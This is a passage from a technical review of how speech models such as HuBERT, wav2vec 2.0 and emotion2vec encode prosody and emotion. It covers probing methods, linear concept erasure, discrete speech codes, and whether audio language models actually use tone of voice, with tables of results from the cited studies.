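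Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured something close to this on real speech. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on transcripts, and Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on audio, to predict sarcasm in MUStARD and ten emotion categories in MSP-Podcast. They then subtracted the information in the text from the information in the audio. The audio added about 0.20 bits on sarcasm and 0.46 bits on emotion, and in both cases provided more than ten times as much information as the text. For telling questions from other sentences, where word order also helps, the audio added 0.38 bits and provided only 2.4 times as much information as the text.

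This is the simple subtraction, which would give 0.20 instead of 0.25 in the invented example. Yadavalli and colleagues justify it by assuming that the audio determines the text, so a good enough audio model already contains all the information in the transcript. The recording does determine the text, but the trained model may not have captured all of that information. They also trained models on audio and text together, but these did worse than the larger Whisper models alone.

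The text estimates look too low, which would inflate the difference. Audio gave about 0.22 bits on sarcasm, so text gave only about 0.02. The simple text classifier that Castro and colleagues trained on MUStARD had an F1 of 64.6. If its accuracy was similar, that alone implies about 0.06 bits, three times as much. On MSP-Podcast, Pepino and colleagues got better results from automatic transcripts than from hand-crafted acoustic features. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold advantage for audio, even though Whisper's features are better than hand-crafted ones. Yadavalli and colleagues say that larger language models might extract more from the text.

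They also attribute nearly all of the added information to prosody, reasoning that other information in the audio, such as background noise and speaker identity, is mostly irrelevant. It is relevant in MUStARD, because some characters are sarcastic far more often than others and the audio includes audience laughter. The 0.20 bits are therefore an estimate of how much the whole soundtrack adds to the transcript. Neither figure describes frozen features, because fine-tuning changed the speech models' weights.

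### Predicting the vectors from named features

The methods so far predict a label from the vectors. The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues, introduced earlier, does the reverse and predicts the vectors from known features, leaving out one group at a time. They fitted a ridge regression to about 230,000 frames of audiobook speech and measured the unexplained variance:

$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{total variation in the vectors}}$$

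If leaving out the word embeddings raises the unexplained variance, the words explain some of the variance in the vectors that pitch, phones and the other groups don't.

Ordinary probes had identified the speaker from wav2vec 2.0 almost perfectly. But removing speaker identity from the encoding probe raised the unexplained variance less than removing the acoustic measurements did, at every layer, and also less than removing the phones. Speaker identity therefore explains little of the variation in the vectors once the acoustic measurements are available.

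After fine-tuning for speaker identification, the top layers showed the opposite pattern. Speaker identity explained nearly all the variation that the regression could account for, and phones explained almost none. However, an ordinary probe could still identify phones above the baseline.

This study did not cover emotion, but the method would suit an acted corpus. One could add the emotion label to the features and see whether leaving it out makes the prediction worse. If it did, the model would represent something about emotion beyond the words, the speaker and the listed measurements of pitch and loudness. A small effect wouldn't show that emotion is hard for a probe to detect, since a probe can work well with a direction that has little variance.

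Shen and colleagues warn that a group's measured contribution depends on how many features it has and how detailed they are, so a single emotion label would be at a disadvantage against dozens of acoustic measurements. Correlation between groups can also hide their contributions. If loudness and anger rise together, removing either changes little, because the regression can use the other instead. Removing both at once shows how much they explain jointly, but not how much of that is due to each.

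### Does removing the words remove too much?

The same ambiguity affects every method in this section when words and tone are correlated. Suppose loudness and negative wording correlate at 0.6 in some corpus. Regressing out the wording then removes 36 percent of the variance in loudness (0.6²), although loudness is a property of the voice. Even if a speech model encodes loudness faithfully, the residual will make it look as if the model encodes only part of it, a problem statisticians call over-control.

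Words and voice carry some of the same information. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) uses language models to estimate this overlap as the amount a text reveals about the prosody of the person reading it. The paper on global prosodic embeddings mentioned earlier argues that making a representation fully insensitive to speaker and wording would lose prosodic details worth keeping.

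He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that linear erasure can't avoid the problem. They worked on images, but the argument carries over. Suppose 70 percent of negatively worded clips are angry, compared with 30 percent of neutrally worded ones, and the rest are calm. An ideal eraser would leave no linear trace of the wording among the angry clips or among the calm ones. All angry clips would then have the mean vector *m*ₐ and all calm clips the mean *m*꜀, whatever the words. The means for the two kinds of wording would be

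$$0.7\,m_a + 0.3\,m_c \quad \text{and} \quad 0.3\,m_a + 0.7\,m_c$$

The means for the two kinds of wording differ by 0.4(*m*ₐ − *m*꜀). LEACE makes these means equal, so *m*ₐ = *m*꜀, and no linear probe can tell anger from calm. The eraser must therefore either destroy the linear signal for anger or leave some trace of the wording within each emotion. This conflict would disappear only if wording and emotion were unrelated, because the factor of 0.4 would then be zero.

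In practice LEACE does some of both. He and colleagues show that the damage falls on comparisons between the most typical cases. In speech, these would be angry clips with negative words and calm clips with neutral words, and erasure would push these two groups towards each other. An emotion probe on erased features could therefore do badly on the clips that people find easiest.

Gentler erasers exist, but they don't solve this problem for probing. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the means only within each class of the main task. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds the condition that the covariance between the vectors and the task label must stay the same. Applied to emotion, that condition would preserve the difference between the average angry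 clip and the average calm clip, even if it came entirely from the words. This is sensible for building a useful classifier with less sensitive information in it, but not for testing whether the model encodes tone, because it can preserve the word information that the test needs to remove.

In the invented example, the 0.25 bits that speech and text share could come from an angry voice accompanying angry words, or equally from HuBERT's representation of the words alone. The raw score of 0.50 includes all of this shared information, so it overstates what the model encodes about delivery if the probe relies on the words. Controlling for the words removes all of it, and the resulting score of 0.25 is too low if the voice carries the same message. We can't tell from these scores alone which source is responsible.

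Either of the two scores can fail as an upper or lower limit. A weak text model does not fully control for the words. If the transcript probe in the example had reached a cross-entropy of only 0.90, and the combined probe 0.48, the speech would seem to add 0.42 bits instead of 0.25, and the increase would come from words that the text model had missed. Errors in automatic transcripts have the same effect.

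Sarcasm can break the limits in the other direction, making the conditional score for the voice higher than its raw score. If sarcasm were purely a mismatch between words and tone, with all four combinations equally common, neither the tone nor the words alone would provide any information about it, but together they would provide the full 1 bit. The probe would need a hidden layer to detect the mismatch and produce this higher score.

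Which score matters depends on the question. A company that already analyses the transcripts of its calls needs the conditional score, because it wants to know what a speech model would add. Excluding the information that the voice and the words share is no loss, since the company already gets it from the transcripts. A researcher who asks whether HuBERT encodes an angry voice needs data in which the voice and the words vary independently. Where such recordings don't exist, reporting both scores at least shows how much of the result could come from either the voice or the words.

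## Which training choices keep or lose paralinguistic information?

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned from volunteers reading books aloud, so an obvious way to make a speech model encode more of the delivery is to train it on livelier speech. Shor, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Paralinguistic Speech Representations Using Self-Supervised Conformers*, tried this early and on a very large scale. They used wav2vec 2.0's training loss on Conformers, which are transformers with a small convolution added to each layer. Some of the models learned from 60,000 hours of audiobooks and others from about 900,000 hours of speech cut from YouTube videos.

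### More speech and livelier speech

Shor and colleagues froze the models, averaged the vectors over each clip and trained linear classifiers on the averages. The tasks included emotion, language identification and detecting whether the speaker wears a face mask. Choosing the best model and layer for each task, they beat earlier results on seven of nine tasks, though the abstract of the conference version (Park, Shor and colleagues, 2022) gives seven of eight. The best all-round model had about 600 million weights and was trained on YouTube. On CREMA-D, where actors say fixed sentences, its layer 12 reached 88.2 percent, against 74.0 for an earlier system that also used video. Shor and colleagues don't say whether the same actors appear in training and test, and an overlap could have raised the score.

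The YouTube models clearly beat the audiobook models on average, but they were also trained on 15 times as much data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. An exception was mask detection, where an audiobook model did best.

WavLM allows a closer comparison because its Base and Base+ versions are the same size, but Base was trained only on audiobooks and Base+ on the broader 94,000-hour mix. *emotion2vec* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lists accuracies on IEMOCAP of 65.9 percent for Base and 68.0 for Base+, and the leaderboard figures that Ioannides and colleagues quote are similar, at 65.9 and 68.7. Ma and colleagues also probed both versions on 12 other emotion corpora in ten languages. Base+ was more accurate on six and Base on the other six. Training on about a hundred times more data, much of it livelier, seems to have helped a little on IEMOCAP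 but not reliably on the other corpora.

The multilingual XLS-R was trained on even more data. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) reports that its training set contains about 437,000 hours of speech, 85 percent of it from the European Parliament. That speech is spontaneous but does not represent the range of emotion in everyday life, which may be one reason XLS-R does not consistently outperform English-only models on emotion.

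A small amount of well-chosen speech may help more. Ma and colleagues produced emotion2vec by continuing to train data2vec 2.0, which had learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks as data2vec, on 262 hours of unlabelled emotional speech. Accuracy on IEMOCAP rose from 68.6 to 71.8 percent. However, those 262 hours include IEMOCAP itself, so the model had already trained on the test recordings, though without their labels. The nine corpora in other languages are a fairer test because they weren't in the training data, and emotion2vec beat data2vec 2.0 on all of them, by 0.5 to 4.0 points.

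### Changing what the model has to predict

The emotion2vec result doesn't come from the data alone, because Ma and colleagues also changed the objective. data2vec 2.0 learns by predicting, for each hidden frame, the vector that a slowly updated copy of the network computes from the full recording. emotion2vec must also predict the average of those vectors over the whole clip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{frame}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}}$$

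Averaging largely cancels out individual speech sounds but preserves a raised voice. With only the frame loss (α = 0), the model still reached 70.9 percent on IEMOCAP. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the continued training and a third from the new loss. That third is less than one point on IEMOCAP and could be noise.

Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, give better evidence that the clip-level loss changes what the model encodes. They raised the pitch or loudness of either a single word or the whole sentence by the same factor. They then converted the model's output to cluster labels and compared the labels for that word. HuBERT and data2vec responded more when only the word changed. Making the whole sentence louder had almost no effect on them, probably because these networks rescale their input, which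 would also explain why Chiu and colleagues had trouble reading a clip's overall energy. emotion2vec was more sensitive to changes in the whole sentence. This is useful for detecting emotion, since an angry person may be loud from start to finish.

Onda and colleagues measured only whether the output changed, and a change can be noise. In the last layer of emotion2vec, with 100 clusters, raising one word's pitch by 15 percent changed about 32 percent of that word's labels, compared with 6 percent for HuBERT. But emotion2vec's labels for the same sentence also varied far more between speakers, so part of its sensitivity may be instability.

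The evidence is less clear on whether frame targets should be cluster labels or continuous vectors. A label discards any difference between two frames in the same cluster, so continuous targets might preserve more of the tone. Ma and colleagues' results on IEMOCAP are consistent with this. They got 67.4 percent from data2vec, which uses continuous targets, and 64.9 percent from HuBERT Base, which uses cluster labels and was trained on the same audiobooks. Zaiem and colleagues found the opposite order with a linear probe. Ma and colleagues' settings probably didn't suit every model, since they got only 37.0 percent from WavLM Base on RAVDESS, little more than half of what Li and colleagues got from the older wav2vec 2.0 Base under a stricter split.

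The training objective can matter even when the data stay the same. *SPEAR* (2025) introduces a model that is similar in size to WavLM Large and trained on the same corpora, but it does better on 12 of the 15 SUPERB tasks, including emotion recognition.

Dutta and Ganapathy (2024), in *Leveraging Content and Acoustic Representations for Speech Emotion Recognition*, made prosody an explicit training target. Starting from WavLM Base, they trained one branch on podcasts to predict pitch, filterbank energies and similar measurements for each frame. A second branch learned to predict a language model's vector for the automatic transcript. The combined model had the best average over eight datasets among the models they compared, but because one branch was trained on the words, that average is only weak evidence of how much the acoustic targets helped.

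Fine-tuning trains a finished model on a new objective. When that objective was speech recognition, fine-tuning lowered emotion scores in the top layer of wav2vec 2.0 and raised its scores for lexical stress. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among speaker traits. After the same kind of fine-tuning, gender and age became much harder to read from the upper layers of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, while dialect and whether someone is a native speaker remained about as readable as before. This makes sense, because transcribing speech requires information about how an accent maps sounds onto letters but can be done without information about how high the voice is.

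Herron and colleagues partly prevented the loss by also training layer 10 of the large models to identify the speaker during the same fine-tuning, which kept gender and age easier to decode. The same method might preserve emotion, but they didn't probe for it.

### A model trained on prosody alone

Wallbridge, Minixhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content*, went further and removed the words from the training data. Their Masked Prosody Model receives only pitch, loudness and whether a voice is present, every 10 milliseconds. They converted each value to one of 128 levels, hid about half of the sequence and trained a Conformer to fill in the hidden parts. Training on over 500 hours of audiobooks took about 30 minutes on specialised chips.

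They varied the length of the hidden stretches from 40 milliseconds to 1.3 seconds. A short gap within a syllable is easy to fill from the surrounding sound. To fill a gap of over a second, the model has to learn how pitch and loudness develop over a phrase. The table gives linear probe results on four tasks: counting syllables, finding phrase boundaries and prominent words in radio news, and recognising the eight emotions in RAVDESS.

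| Features | Error in syllable count (%) | Phrase boundaries (F1) | Prominence (F1) | Emotion (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, loudness and voicing, unprocessed | 23.3 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Masked Prosody Model, 40 ms gaps | 14.9 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 15 |
| Masked Prosody Model, 160 ms gaps | 15.3 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 17 |
| Masked Prosody Model, 1.3 s gaps | 16.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 21 |
| Masked Prosody Model, random lengths | 15.7 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 24 |
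| HuBERT Base | 12.9 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 63 |

Hiding short stretches works best for syllables, medium ones for phrase boundaries and prominence, and long ones for emotion. Random lengths do reasonably well on everything. The emotion scores are low, but 24 percent is well above the 13.3 percent from always giving the most common answer. wav2vec 2.0 hides stretches that average much less than 1.3 seconds, so longer ones might help full speech models with emotion too, though Wallbridge and colleagues didn't test that.

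With a larger probe of about five million weights, the Masked Prosody Model caught up with HuBERT on phrase boundaries (0.53 against 0.52) and passed it on prominence (0.65 against 0.61), even though it was never given speech sounds. This shows that these two properties depend mostly on pitch, loudness and timing. On emotion, however, it scored 37 percent against HuBERT's 65.

The words can't explain HuBERT's lead, since the sentences in RAVDESS are fixed. Wallbridge and colleagues conclude that emotion also depends on other features of the voice. Breathiness and tension are likely candidates, because they change the balance between low and high frequencies without changing the pitch contour. The researchers probably also widened the gap by normalising pitch and loudness within each clip, which removes the overall rise in both that marks an angry clip. They also don't say whether the test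 actors appear in training. If they do, the familiar voices would help HuBERT more than a model with only normalised contours.

### Turning vectors into codes

Many speech generators are language models that predict the next unit of speech, as a text model predicts the next word. They need a finite vocabulary, so engineers usually cluster the vectors from one layer of a model such as HuBERT and replace each frame with the number of the nearest cluster centre. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard pipeline. HuBERT Large produces about 1.6 million bits per second at 32 bits per number. With 500 clusters, each frame needs only about nine bits (log₂ 500), which reduces the rate to 448 bits per second.

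Clustering frames into discrete codes can discard delivery. Suppose each frame's vector is a single number, the sum of a part for the speech sound and a part for the delivery. Two sounds have the values −10 and +10, an angry voice adds 1, and a calm voice subtracts 1. The angry frames are then −9 and 11, and the calm frames are −11 and 9. Clustering into two groups puts the centres at −10 and +10, so the angry and calm versions of each sound get the same code, and no later processing of the codes can tell them apart.

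If both sounds are equally common, averaging the frames before coding them gives +1 for the angry clip and −1 for the calm one, and a second set of clusters, fitted to averages, can separate them. This works less well on short stretches. In a word where 60 percent of the frames are the second sound, the imbalance alone shifts the average by 2, more than the voice does.

In *Segmentation-Variant Codebooks for Preservation of Paralinguistic and Prosodic Information*, Sanders, Li and colleagues (2025) averaged frozen HuBERT Large vectors over each phone, word and utterance, and gave each level its own 500 codes, alongside the usual codes for single frames. A linear probe for emotion on IEMOCAP was 50.7 percent accurate using one code per utterance. When they coded the frames first and averaged afterwards, accuracy was 28.3 percent, close to guessing among four emotions. For prominent words,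 F1 was 0.34 when they averaged first and 0.12 when they coded first.

They then compared the full system with ordinary frame codes and with the original vectors, using the F1 scores of a linear probe given one frame at a time.

| Input to the probe | Bits per second | Happy | Sad | Angry | Neutral | Prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 frame codes | 448 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
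| 2,000 frame codes | 548 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Codes at four levels | 509–518 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Original vectors | about 1.6 million | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The four-level codes come close to the original vectors on emotion and use fewer bits than the 2,000 frame codes. But the comparison favors them, because each of their frames also contains the code for the whole utterance, while the probe on the original vectors gets only what HuBERT encoded in a single frame. A probe on the averaged original vectors would be a stricter comparison. Prominence, which depends on single words, is mostly lost with every kind of code.

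The same pattern appears when a synthesiser turns the codes back into speech. A classifier recognised the speaking style in 88.4 percent of the original recordings and in 74.7 percent of those rebuilt from the original vectors. Accuracy fell to 24.5 percent with 500 frame codes, 31.6 percent with 2,000 and 41.2 percent with four levels. The method also needs a transcript, because Sanders and colleagues find the phones and words by aligning the text with the audio. Their bit counts leave out the bits needed to store those boundaries.

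A remedy that takes less computation is to fit the clusters to different speech. Onda and colleagues clustered the same frozen models on acted emotional speech instead of audiobooks, and the codes usually became more sensitive to pitch. For layer 10 of HuBERT with 100 clusters, raising a word's pitch by 15 percent changed 7.1 percent of its codes, up from 5.9 percent. The codes also became more sensitive to the speaker. In HuBERT's last layer with 2,000 clusters, averaging neighbouring frames over about 200 milliseconds before clustering increased sensitivity to pitch and reduced sensitivity to the speaker.

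Engineers can also keep more codes per frame. In residual quantisation, the first stage approximates the frame's vector, and each later stage approximates the remaining error. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Aware Quantization for Discrete Speech Representations*, applied up to 24 such stages to HuBERT Large, WavLM Large and a version of emotion2vec. With only the first three or four stages, emotion recognition dropped sharply. It dropped less for emotion2vec, even though its codebooks had only two entries per stage, compared with 1,024 for the other models. Zhou and colleagues infer that training on emotional speech makes a model represent emotion in a more compact part of the space. However, emotion2vec used its own classifier, while HuBERT and WavLM used newly trained probes.

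Many systems also lose timing information because they delete repeated codes to shorten the sequence, so a drawn-out "sooo" can end up with the same codes as a quick "so". In GSLM2, Higuchi and colleagues combine codes from several layers and drop a frame only if none of its codes has changed, which keeps some of that information. They built GSLM2 to learn vocabulary, grammar and meaning from speech, and their main results concern those abilities, so it is unclear how much tone the extra codes carry.

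### Adding prosody from outside

Another option is to supply prosody separately, but any gain may come from the extra training rather than the prosody. *Pitch Accent Detection improves Pretrained Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that wav2vec 2.0 transcribes better when it is also trained to detect pitch accents. Moon and Brenner point out that the comparison was with a model trained on transcription alone, so any second task might have produced the benefit.

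Their own study of frozen HuBERT Base avoids this problem by comparing a plain recogniser (Baseline) with two versions that have the same extra modules, one fed zeros (Null) and one fed prosody features (Learned). Both of these versions have 12.16 million trainable weights. The prosody features are 64 numbers per frame from a separate network trained to predict pitch, change in pitch, voicing, loudness and the balance between low and high frequencies.

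The table shows changes in word error rate, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. For the last column, Moon and Brenner gave the finished Learned system the prosody of a different recording.

| Corpus | Null minus Baseline | Learned minus Null (95% interval) | Learned, after swapping in the wrong prosody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye (interviews) | −1.45 | +0.07 (−0.22 to +0.34) | +0.42 |
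| Switchboard (telephone calls) | −0.71 | −0.09 (−0.21 to +0.03) | +1.06 |
| AMI (meetings) | −0.89 | 0.00 (−0.27 to +0.28) | +1.01 |

The prosody features brought no gain over zeros, but the wrong prosody made the Learned system worse, so it did rely on them. Moon and Brenner suggest that HuBERT's vectors already contain much of the same information, which fits the evidence that linear probes can recover pitch and loudness from those vectors.

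The result is for transcription, where prosody has little to add, so it doesn't show that extra prosody would be useless for emotion. Prosody can help a lot when a model otherwise has only the words. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), a language model receives speech as a transcript plus a stream of prosody vectors. Without the prosody vectors, its average accuracy on emotion, gender, age and accent fell from 64.8 to 38.1 percent, while its accuracy on questions about meaning hardly changed. Running Moon and Brenner's three arms on frozen HuBERT with emotion labels instead of transcripts would show whether HuBERT's features leave out any prosody that an emotion classifier could use.

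## Do systems use the information that a probe finds?

HuBERT is not trained on any task that involves emotion, so whether it uses information about emotion has no clear meaning until engineers connect it to something that produces an answer. For example, if they connect a speech model to a language model and ask how a caller feels, a probe might find clear signs of anger in the system's internal vectors even though the system answers "neutral".

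A simple case shows how this can happen. Let *h* be the vector for a recording. Suppose the system's preference for "angry" over "neutral" is a weighted sum of its entries, *u*ᵀ*h*, while the probe computes a different weighted sum, *w*ᵀ*h*. If the vector shifts by *d*, the two scores change by

$$\Delta_{\text{answer}} = u^\top d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{probe}} = w^\top d$$

When the system's preference is zero and the probe's score is not, the probe detects something that has no effect on the answer. For example, let the first entry of *h* describe the words and the second the tone, with *u* = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 1). Neutral words in an angry voice give *h* = (0, 1). The probe's score is *w·h* = 1, but the system's preference for "angry" is *u·h* = 0. The same thing can happen in a real network, where the layers after *h* are nonlinear.

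Most of the evidence comes from speech language models, which pass the output of a speech encoder to a language model that answers in text. This evidence applies only indirectly to self-supervised models, because many speech language models use an encoder trained with transcripts. Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, for example, both use Whisper's encoder. Still, Koduru and colleagues could read speaking style from Whisper's last encoder layer with about 83 percent accuracy, so such an encoder can pass on much information about delivery.

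### Answers compared with classifiers

Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, compared systems' own answers with the labels that classifiers can predict from their layers. They used ten tasks from Dynamic-SUPERB, including classifying seven emotions in MELD, detecting sarcasm in MUStARD, and identifying a word's stressed syllable, which a dictionary can largely solve. They first tested the systems zero-shot, meaning without training on the task, by supplying a recording and a written question and taking the label the system rated most probable. Then they trained small neural networks as classifiers on each layer's features, using five-fold cross-validation.

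The scores are F1 averaged equally over the classes. Across eight systems, the zero-shot scores ranged from 1.7 to 19.7 on emotion (random guessing scored 11.3), 2.6 to 14.5 on syllable stress (random 12.6) and 35.1 to 49.1 on sarcasm (random 49.4). No system beat random guessing on sarcasm, and only one clearly did on emotion. The classifiers scored much higher.

| System and method | Emotion | Syllable stress | Sarcasm |
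|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 11.3 | 12.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, own answers | 11.5 | 6.3 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, classifier on last layer | 27.5 | 34.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, best classifier | 33.9 | 44.1 | 75.8 |
| Whisper Large v3, own answers | 4.6 | 14.5 | 36.3 |
| Whisper Large v3, best classifier | 28.8 | 48.2 | 79.3 |
| SeamlessM4T Medium, own answers | 7.3 | 13.8 | 42.9 |
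| SeamlessM4T Medium, best classifier | 23.9 | 45.8 | 78.1 |

Whisper and SeamlessM4T were trained to transcribe and translate speech, not to answer questions about it, so their low zero-shot scores are unsurprising. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct was trained to follow instructions, yet a classifier on its last layer, just before the model produces its answer, beat the model's own answers on all three tasks. This suggests that useful information was still present near the output, although some of it may have been about the words rather than the delivery.

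Some of the systems' answers probably didn't depend on the recording. If a system gives the same answer to every clip in a two-way task and is right on a share *p* of them, its average F1 is *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 35.06 on a 100-point scale when *p* = 0.54. The base version of Qwen2-Audio and the large version of SeamlessM4T both scored 35.06 on sarcasm with all three wordings of the question, so they almost certainly gave the same answer to every clip.

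But a failure like this may come from how the question is worded rather than from the model. On the same emotion recordings, base Qwen2-Audio scored 2.7 with one wording and 26.5 with another. The second score is close to what classifiers reach on several of these systems.

The comparison also exaggerates how much information about delivery the systems leave unused. The classifiers learned from labeled examples, while the systems had to work out the task from one sentence. The best-classifier rows report the highest score from more than a dozen sets of features (34 for Qwen2-Audio-Instruct), and sarcasm scores often varied by about ten points between folds. A stress classifier can also learn which words go with which answer, and a sarcasm classifier can recognise the characters in MUStARD. The results therefore show that Qwen2-Audio-Instruct leaves some decodable information unused when it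 hasn't been trained for the task, but not that this information is tone of voice.

### Recordings in which the words and the voice disagree

Varying how well the words match the voice is a more direct way to see what a system relies on. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion. In some clips, such as those from RAVDESS and CREMA-D, the words are neutral and only the voice carries emotion. In others, from corpora such as IEMOCAP and MELD, the words and voice are supposed to agree. A third group contains sarcastic lines from MUStARD++, in which the words and voice conflict, and a fourth contains laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. The systems received the transcript, the recording or both.

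The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | Neutral words, recording | Neutral words, recording and transcript | Conflict, recording | Conflict, recording and transcript | No words, recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 16.9 | 16.9 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 38.5 | 39.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
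| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 15.7 |

When the words are neutral and the systems get only the recording, four of the five score higher than they would by always giving the most common answer, so they use the voice to some extent. They still do far worse than a small probe on frozen wav2vec 2.0, which labels about 70 percent of RAVDESS clips correctly, even for new speakers. The probe has the advantage of training on similar clips, and the LISTEN questions mix several corpora, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

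The most telling result is that Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 34.0 to 19.8 percent when it received the transcript along with the recording. The recording was the same, so every cue the system had used before was still available, but adding the neutral words in writing made it use those cues less. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, so not all such systems behave this way.

The text-only scores on neutral words are much higher, up to 96.6 percent, but they are little evidence of understanding. The correct answer for a neutral transcript is always "neutral", so a system that always gave that answer would score 100 percent.

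Chen and colleagues interpret the results for conflicting cues as partial success. The systems often answered "ridicule" or "frustration", which the researchers take as a sign that the systems noticed the conflict without identifying the specific emotion. The scores don't show this clearly. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both inputs, did noticeably better than always choosing the most common answer, by 3.6 points. The 381 questions in this part of the benchmark are divided among three kinds of input, and even if all of them had the same input, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

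The benchmark also has a stricter baseline, which estimates how often a system would be right by chance if it kept its own mix of answers:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Acc}] = \sum_i p_i\, q_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of clips to which the system gives answer *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share for which that answer is correct. On conflicting cues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.6 against a baseline of 23.3, so its choices depended on the individual clip. Baichuan-Omni scored 36.0 against 32.0, so almost all of its apparent success came from favouring common answers.

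The conflicting cues in MUStARD++ aren't always words and voice. The voice was the deciding cue in only 22 percent of its sarcastic clips, so a system could use the voice perfectly and still miss many of the others. The clips meant to have matching cues may not all have them, because the researchers checked this using information about each corpus as a whole. In MELD, one of the source corpora, at least one line with cheerful words is labeled "disgust".

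On laughs and sighs, every system scored below 32.6 percent, the score from always giving the most common answer. Frozen self-supervised models also do poorly on wordless sounds, which suggests that some of the problem may start in the encoder. It is hard to say how much information about these sounds the language model received and could have used.

### Asking the system to transcribe first

The wording of a request can change how much a system uses the voice. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-Audio-Instruct and Audio Flamingo 3 on 35 emotion corpora in 15 languages, using five versions of the request. One asked for the emotion directly. Three others asked the system first to transcribe the speech, to describe the sound of the voice, or to do both. The fifth also asked for an explanation.

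Transcribing first usually lowered average F1 on acted speech. It did so on 22 of the 28 acted corpora for Qwen2-Audio-Instruct and on 25 for Audio Flamingo 3. The largest drops for Qwen2-Audio-Instruct were 46.7 points on CREMA-D and 37.6 on TESS, two corpora whose transcripts contain no clue to the emotion. An F1 score can't fall below zero, so the model must have scored at least 46.7 on CREMA-D when asked directly. It can therefore use acted delivery quite well, but transcribing the words first can take away most of that ability.

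On natural speech, transcribing first raised Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's score on six of seven corpora, which fits the evidence that the words in such recordings often match the emotion. It lowered Audio Flamingo 3's score on all seven, including the English ones, so whether it helps depends on the system as well as the speech.

Qwen2-Audio-Instruct scored best when asked to describe the voice first on 16 of the 28 acted corpora, but on only two of the seven natural ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the description helps the system attend to vocal cues when the words are fixed. Asking Audio Flamingo 3 to describe the voice first lowered its score on 28 of the 35 corpora, and the direct question worked best on 25. Asking for both a transcript and a description did not improve on the other prompts for either system.

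Even with the best wording for each corpus, both systems stayed below supervised baselines on all 30 corpora that allowed a comparison. Audio Flamingo 3 was trained on IEMOCAP and MELD, which may have influenced its results. Qwen2-Audio's developers haven't disclosed their training data, so some of its success on well-known acted corpora could come from training on them.

A single zero-shot score therefore measures how a system responds to one wording of a request. A system that fails to report the speaker's emotion may still be able to use the voice. Testing several wordings gives a fairer estimate, but the researcher should choose the wording on clips that aren't used for the final score.

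### Does disagreement between words and voice cause errors?

LISTEN sorts clips into groups, but words and voice can disagree to any degree. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured the disagreement on a continuous scale and tested whether it predicts errors. They estimated the valence, arousal and dominance of each transcript by averaging ratings of its words from a lexicon. For the voice, they used a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned to predict the same three ratings. Each clip then has one point for its words and another for its voice, and the distance between them is

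$$d = \sqrt{(v_t - v_a)^2 + (a_t - a_a)^2 + (d_t - d_a)^2}$$

where *v*, *a* and *d* on the right are valence, arousal and dominance, and the subscripts *t* and *a* stand for text and audio. If the words score (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) and the voice scores (−0.4, 0.5, 0.2), the distance is about 1.08. Jing and Laban fitted a mixture of two bell curves to these distances and used the probability that a clip belongs to the curve with the larger mean as its incongruence score. The scores correlated at 0.65 with people's judgements of mismatch.

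They then fitted a separate logistic regression of errors on this score for each of three corpora, controlling for the correct emotion, the length of the clip and several other properties. The corpora were eNTERFACE, in which people speak lines written for a particular emotion, MELD, and CMU-MOSEI, a set of online monologues. The results below are for GPT-audio, an OpenAI model that accepts text and sound. An odds ratio of 1.2 means the odds of an error are 1.2 times as high when the incongruence score is one standard deviation higher.

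| Corpus | Odds ratio, transcript only (95% interval) | Odds ratio, transcript and recording (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE | 0.85 (0.73–0.98) | 1.25 (1.04–1.49) |
| CMU-MOSEI | 1.22 (1.12–1.33) | 1.20 (1.11–1.30) |
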